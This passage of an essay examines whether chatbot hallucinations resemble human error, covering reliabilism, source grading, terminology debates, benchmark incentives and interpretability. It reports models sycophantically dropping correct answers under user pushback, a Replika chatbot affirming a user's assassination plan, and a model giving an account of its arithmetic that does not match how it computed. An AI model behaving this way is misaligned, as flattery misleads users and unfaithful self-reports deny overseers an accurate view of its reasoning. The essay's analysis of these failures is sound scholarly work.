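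Accuracy and reliability can even move in opposite directions. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 percent of the questions correctly, up from 65.4 percent for Fable 5. But when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often, in 72.6 percent of cases compared with 63.6 percent for Fable 5. By the same calculation, the share of definite answers that were true fell slightly, from about 75 to 74 percent.

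Newer models soon followed. By 17 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led on accuracy, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The questions are hard by design, so the same models are presumably right more often about everyday matters.

A process that is right 93 percent of the time on hard questions seems fairly reliable, so the best results of 2026 support Šekrst's claim better than the figures she had in 2024. It is less clear that 76 percent would be enough. Getting models to decline questions they would probably get wrong is also a more important remedy than her discussion of retrieval and training suggests. It is not always obvious, though, which model's error rate applies. In its general testing of Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis used a setting in which older Claude models handled requests flagged as unsafe,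 and these models produced about 4 percent of the output. So someone who asks "Claude" a question may get an answer from a different process than the one that produced the published score.

### Grading the sources

If a chatbot's reliability depends partly on what it retrieves, engineers also need a way to tell good sources from bad ones. In her paper on justification logic, Šekrst proposes one. Justification logic, which the logician Sergei Artemov developed, attaches a reason to each statement. The formula *t*:*X* means that *t* justifies *X*. Šekrst would have a program break a chatbot's answer into separate claims, search the web for each, and grade the reason by the website it comes from:

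- *t*1: scientific papers, government pages, and encyclopedias that the public can't edit
- *t*2: reliable sources that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia
- *t*3: established news organisations
- *t*4: social media
- *t*5: blogs, forums and other unverified sites

In mathematics one can add the rule *t*:*X* → *X*, since whatever has a proof is true. Šekrst rejects this rule for chatbots, because a social media post may count as a reason for a false claim. She keeps a rule for combining reasons, *s*:(*F* → *G*) → (*t*:*F* → [*s*·*t*]:*G*). Suppose one source supports "Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa in 1503", and another supports "if he painted it in 1503, he painted it before Shakespeare was born". The program can combine them into a reason to believe he painted it before Shakespeare was born. Šekrst suggests that if both reasons have high grades, there is no need to search for the conclusion,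 because "the logic guarantees it".

But without the rule Šekrst rejects, the logic guarantees only that the conclusion has a reason behind it. If two independent premises each have a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 81 percent. The conclusion should therefore get a lower grade than its premises, and a long chain of steps could end in a claim that is probably false. She also suggests that two *t*2 sources together could count for nearly as much as a *t*1 source. That makes sense if they are independent, but websites often copy from one another. She gives sample code for the grading step but reports no error rates, so it is unknown how many hallucinations her scheme would catch.

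### Having reasons and passing on information

Internalists would object that no degree of reliability is enough. In an example from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, a man called Norman has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. It leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was unjustified because, from Norman's point of view, it was no better than a random hunch. An LLM that never gave a wrong date would be in a similar position if it had beliefs but no grasp of why they were likely to be true.

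Chatbots can produce reasons when users ask for them, and Šekrst notes that a model can supply sources for its claims. But a model generates its reasons the same way it generates its answers, and it can invent a citation as easily as a date. Grading the sources would help, because each claim would then come with a reason that someone could inspect. But a program separate from the LLM attaches the grades, so this shows at most that the user has a reason.

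Hila draws much the same distinction. On his account, LLMs come close to meeting reliabilism's requirements because they can reliably pass on claims that people have justified. They lack reflective justification, which requires understanding why a claim is true. Someone who rejects internalism can ignore this objection, and Šekrst's neutrality lets her do so too. But the same neutrality means she can't use reliabilism to show that chatbots know things, only that they would know things if reliabilism were true and the problem about belief had a solution.

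Much of this difficulty disappears if we ask what the user can know. People learn the temperature from thermometers that know nothing, and they may be able to learn the date of a painting from a chatbot in the same way. The user has beliefs, so Goldman's theory applies to the user without any analogy. The process to assess is the user's habit of believing the chatbot's answers, which depends on the user as well as the machine. Someone who believed every definite answer that Claude Fable 5.1 gave to the benchmark's questions would be wrong about a quarter of the time, but could do much better with the same model by opening the cited page before believing an answer. Šekrst's point about reducing hallucinations is most convincing here, since fewer false statements from chatbots should mean fewer false beliefs among the people who trust them. Hila worries that when this trust becomes routine,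 people who get reliable answers without effort may stop trying to understand the reasons for them.

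## How machine errors compare with human errors

Šekrst also supports her analogy by comparing chatbots' errors with people's. She starts with the word "hallucination", which she takes from psychology with some misgivings.

### Seeing what isn't there

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. Šekrst takes this definition from Flavie Waters and Charles Fernyhough, and distinguishes true hallucinations from pseudohallucinations, in which the person recognises that the perception isn't real. A man who hears a voice in an empty room and goes looking for the speaker is having a true hallucination.

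Šekrst sees a similarity between the two types of AI hallucination, intrinsic and extrinsic, and the human division into true hallucinations and pseudohallucinations, but the divisions don't match. The AI types differ in how an output relates to a source, while the human types differ in how an experience seems to the person having it. A chatbot that dates the Mona Lisa to 1815 hasn't misperceived the painting, because it wasn't looking at anything. The analogy was closer in computer vision, where researchers first used "hallucination" for details that a program added to an image.

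Part of the analogy with human hallucination holds. An extrinsic hallucination has no supporting source, much as a hallucinated voice has no external stimulus. Either can still be right by accident, as when someone hallucinates a cat while a real one is hiding behind the curtain. But this similarity applies only to unsupported statements, and Šekrst limits her discussion to false claims about the world.

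In her paper on justification logic, Šekrst calls "hallucination" a misnomer and connects chatbots' errors with unjustified "beliefs" rather than failures of perception. A false sentence does resemble a false belief more than a false perception. But "belief" is also a mental term, and she has to put it in quotation marks.

### Confabulation, bullshit or plain error

Some critics prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". A patient with memory loss confabulates when he sincerely says he spent the morning at the office, though he spent it in a hospital bed. The journalist Benj Edwards argued in 2023 that this word suits chatbots better, because they fill gaps with plausible words and don't intend to deceive anyone. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object that confabulation of this kind happens when people seem to remember events from their own past, and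 chatbots have no personal past. People also confabulate to make sense of their lives, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do that.

Others prefer the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which is not. Hicks has summarised their view as that ChatGPT is a soft bullshitter and may be a hard one. They argue for the hard version on the grounds that the program's task is to make readers think they are reading the words of a being with intentions and beliefs.

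Pantsar and Fabry reply that describing a chatbot as if it had intentions doesn't give it any, and that its developers' intentions would not be its own. They think even soft bullshit requires an agenda, which ChatGPT lacks. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* defends the word "bullshit" more simply, on the grounds that chatbots cannot care about the truth. But a misprinted railway timetable can't care either, and nobody would call it a bullshitter. Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter is a criticism because the person it describes could have cared about the truth.

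Pantsar and Fabry judge all these words by George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory of metaphor, in which a metaphor explains one domain by mapping another onto it. A metaphor can fail because the two domains are too different, because no workable mapping connects them, or because the domain it borrows from is unclear. Pantsar and Fabry think "hallucination" fails in all three ways, because chatbots have no conscious perception, producing language is a kind of action rather than perception, and researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are. They suggest plain words such as "inaccurate" and "factually incorrect". They answer the objection that this is only a quarrel about words by saying that some users may take the metaphors literally and start treating chatbots as if they had beliefs or feelings.

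Their test is rather strict, since engineers can define "hallucination" and count cases without agreement from psychiatrists. But the plain words have a practical advantage because they distinguish false statements from unsupported ones and imply nothing about minds.

### When the person has the delusion

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people can hallucinate *with* chatbots. She sets aside the question of whether chatbots themselves hallucinate. Her argument draws on theories of distributed cognition, which hold that thinking can extend beyond the brain. Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the well-known example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook to find a museum. They argue that the notebook is part of his memory.

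Osler replaces Otto's notebook with a chatbot that stores his past conversations. If the chatbot lists the nonexistent "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" among Otto's favourite places and shows him a generated picture of himself there, he may seem to remember visiting it. On Osler's account, the hallucination is the distorted process of remembering, which involves both Otto and the chatbot.

The error can also start with the person. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was an assassin from the *Star Wars* universe, and for weeks he had discussed his plans with "Sarai", a companion chatbot on Replika. Its replies affirmed his belief and called the plan wise. Doctors later judged that he was suffering from psychosis. Osler argues that the delusion was distributed between Chail and the chatbot,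 which was both a planning tool and a companion that seemed to confirm his view of reality.

Osler doesn't have to credit the chatbot with a mind, because Chail had the beliefs. We could accept her description of the danger without her theory and say that the delusion was his and the chatbot reinforced it. Either way, an error rate would miss much of the harm, because "That's very wise" is not a factual claim like a wrong date, and it mattered because of who was reading it. Osler acknowledges that most of her examples are delusions, or false beliefs, rather than hallucinations in the clinical sense.

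### Do people and chatbots go wrong for the same reason?

Šekrst points out that people also make the kinds of errors that machines make. That alone shows little, since a stopped clock and a tired accountant can both be wrong. For a closer parallel, the errors would need to have similar causes.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares LLMs to students taking exams. Students who don't know an answer may guess on a multiple-choice exam or bluff on a written one, because a blank gets no points. Most tests of LLMs reward guessing in the same way. According to the researchers, however, people learn outside school that admitting uncertainty can help them, whereas developers mostly judge models by exams, so the models are always in "test-taking" mode.

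*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

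Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and declining to answer earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. If wrong answers lose no points, it should always guess. With the rules stated, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

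Exam pressure explains why guessing survives later training, but the guesses begin in the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues relate this to an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test set in which half the statements come from the training text, which we assume is free of errors, and half are random errors. We use the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that

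error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| and |*E*| count the possible valid statements and errors, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text overall. For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model misjudged 20 percent of statements about birthdays, it would generate false ones at least about 40 percent of the time. In a simplified setting, they also show that the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

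This result helps Šekrst's argument in one way, because it doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. Any system that learns from limited examples will have gaps, and so do people. But a person who has never heard a stranger's birthday usually says so, while a model that has only completed the first stage of training tends to produce a date anyway.

The student who bluffs is the closest human case, but she knows she is guessing and does it to get marks. The mathematics does not require a model to have this awareness or aim, since training could favour guessing without either.

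### Correcting a chatbot

Šekrst next argues that LLMs, like people, can revise their beliefs. When a user contradicts a wrong answer, a GPT model will often respond "I apologize for the oversight" and take the new information into account, though she adds that it may or may not reason correctly afterwards. Elsewhere she notes that a user can also get a model to change its answer by falsely claiming expertise, and concludes that belief revisions must be justified.

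A good test is therefore whether models keep correct answers when users challenge them. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two very small models trivia questions and then challenged their answers with one of four scripted replies. The models changed 41.8 and 43.1 percent of their right answers to wrong ones, but corrected only about 13 percent of their wrong answers. At those rates, a user who challenged every answer would improve accuracy only if the model was initially right less than about 24 percent of the time. Challenging only the wrong answers would work better, but the user would already have to know which ones were wrong.

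Larger models also yield to pushback from users, though less often. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers. When the user asserted something false, models abandoned correct judgments in 13 to 27.5 percent of cases. o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, did so in 18 percent. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy.

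The length of the reply may also affect whether a model keeps a right answer. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and limited how much they could write before answering again. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 38.7 percent of its right answers when the limit cut its reply short and 12.4 percent when it finished. Finishing the reasoning might protect a right answer. But harder questions may also produce longer replies, so the interruption may not explain the whole gap.

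A model's apology is poor evidence that it has revised anything. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) covers 32,340 responses by 14 models to simulated users who disputed their answers. The models validated the user in 85 percent of responses but kept their original claim in 65 percent, so at least half did both. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots produce apologies only because they echo what people say, and that there are reasons to doubt they can apologise at all.

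This mixture of agreement and disagreement can also confuse users. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that some models contest users' false statements, but often indirectly or with mixed signals. The responses did little to correct or prevent misconceptions among participants.

Both people and chatbots can give way under pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who judged the lengths of lines went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about a third of the time. Some later said they had known the group was wrong, so they had changed their answers without changing their beliefs. It is much harder to show that a chatbot has a belief behind its answer. Šekrst draws a similar contrast in her paper on consciousness, where she writes that a student fits each mistake into a wider understanding of the subject, while a model's corrections seem mechanical.

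### Looking inside the black box

Šekrst's last parallel is that brains and neural networks are both opaque. Engineers call deep learning a "black box" because they can't easily see why a network gives a particular output. She compares this with the generality problem because in both cases we struggle to say exactly which process is at work. She hopes explainable AI can help.

Explainable AI includes models that are simple enough to follow, such as decision trees, and methods for explaining complex ones after training. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the complex one for inputs near the original. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses game theory to calculate how much each part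 of the input contributed to the output.

Suppose a model gives "1503" a probability of 2 percent when the prompt mentions neither Leonardo nor the Mona Lisa, 10 percent when it mentions only Leonardo, 50 percent when it mentions only the painting and 70 percent when it mentions both. Adding the painting raises the probability by 48 points if it comes first and by 60 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 54. Leonardo gets the average of 8 and 20, which is 14. Together they account for the full rise of 68 points. With 30 words there would be more than a billion combinations. In practice programs have to estimate the result, which illustrates Šekrst's point that explanations can require too much computation.

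Šekrst suggests that saliency maps could bring us closer to the detailed process types that Lyons wanted. But these methods show which parts of the input mattered, not whether the process tends to produce true answers. For example, "Mona Lisa" might be the most influential part of the input whether the model gives the correct date, 1503, or the wrong one, 1815.

Tracing what happens inside the network can show more. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute made of "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and mapped how these affected one another for a given prompt. They then strengthened or weakened features in the original model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the map.

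Researchers found a circuit in a language model that makes it decline to answer by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features that suppress this circuit, and the model answers. The model declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, it made up an answer. Some ordinary hallucinations seem to arise similarly. For example, the model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a famous paper he didn't write.

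This is a closer parallel to human error than any in Šekrst's paper, since people also mistake familiarity for knowledge, as when a student feels sure she knows an author's work but can't name a book. It also suggests that the model's guesses differ internally, though a signal that a name is familiar is not the same as knowing that one is guessing.

The same researchers found that the model's explanation of its arithmetic didn't match how it had reached the answer. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, its output described the standard school method of carrying the one. People's explanations can be just as unreliable. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings but denied that position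 had influenced them.

So brains and neural networks are both opaque, but for different reasons. Neuroscientists can't record everything a living brain does. Engineers can read every number in a network, run it again and change one part at a time, but they often don't know what the numbers mean. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Aamir and Bin Adil searched their two models' internal vectors for a simple pattern that would predict when a model was about to give in to a user, but found none they could use.

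### Is all perception hallucination?

In her paper on consciousness, Šekrst extends the comparison to ordinary perception. The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls perception "controlled hallucination" because the brain constructs a model of the world rather than receiving a picture of it. Šekrst quotes his remark that when we agree about our hallucinations, "we call it reality". She suggests that LLMs might also produce controlled hallucinations as they adapt to their data. Both brains and LLMs, she writes, lack access to objective truth and rely on internal models that work for their purposes.

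This captures the important point that the same process produces an LLM's true and false statements. The idea of adaptation also fits the work of Kalai and colleagues surprisingly well, since guessing is a good adaptation to exams that never penalise it.

Comparing LLM hallucination to human perception depends on using "hallucination" more broadly than usual. If all perception is hallucination, then seeing a real cat is a hallucination, and by the same reasoning so is every LLM output, including the correct ones. Šekrst soon returns, however, to calling only unjustified outputs hallucinations.

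She also says little about the word "controlled". On Seth's view, signals from the senses continually correct the brain's predictions, which is why most people agree about whether there is a cat on the sofa. An LLM working from its training alone has no such check while it writes. If it generates 1815, no signal from the painting corrects it. Retrieval comes closer to such a check, but it supplies only more text, which may itself be wrong.
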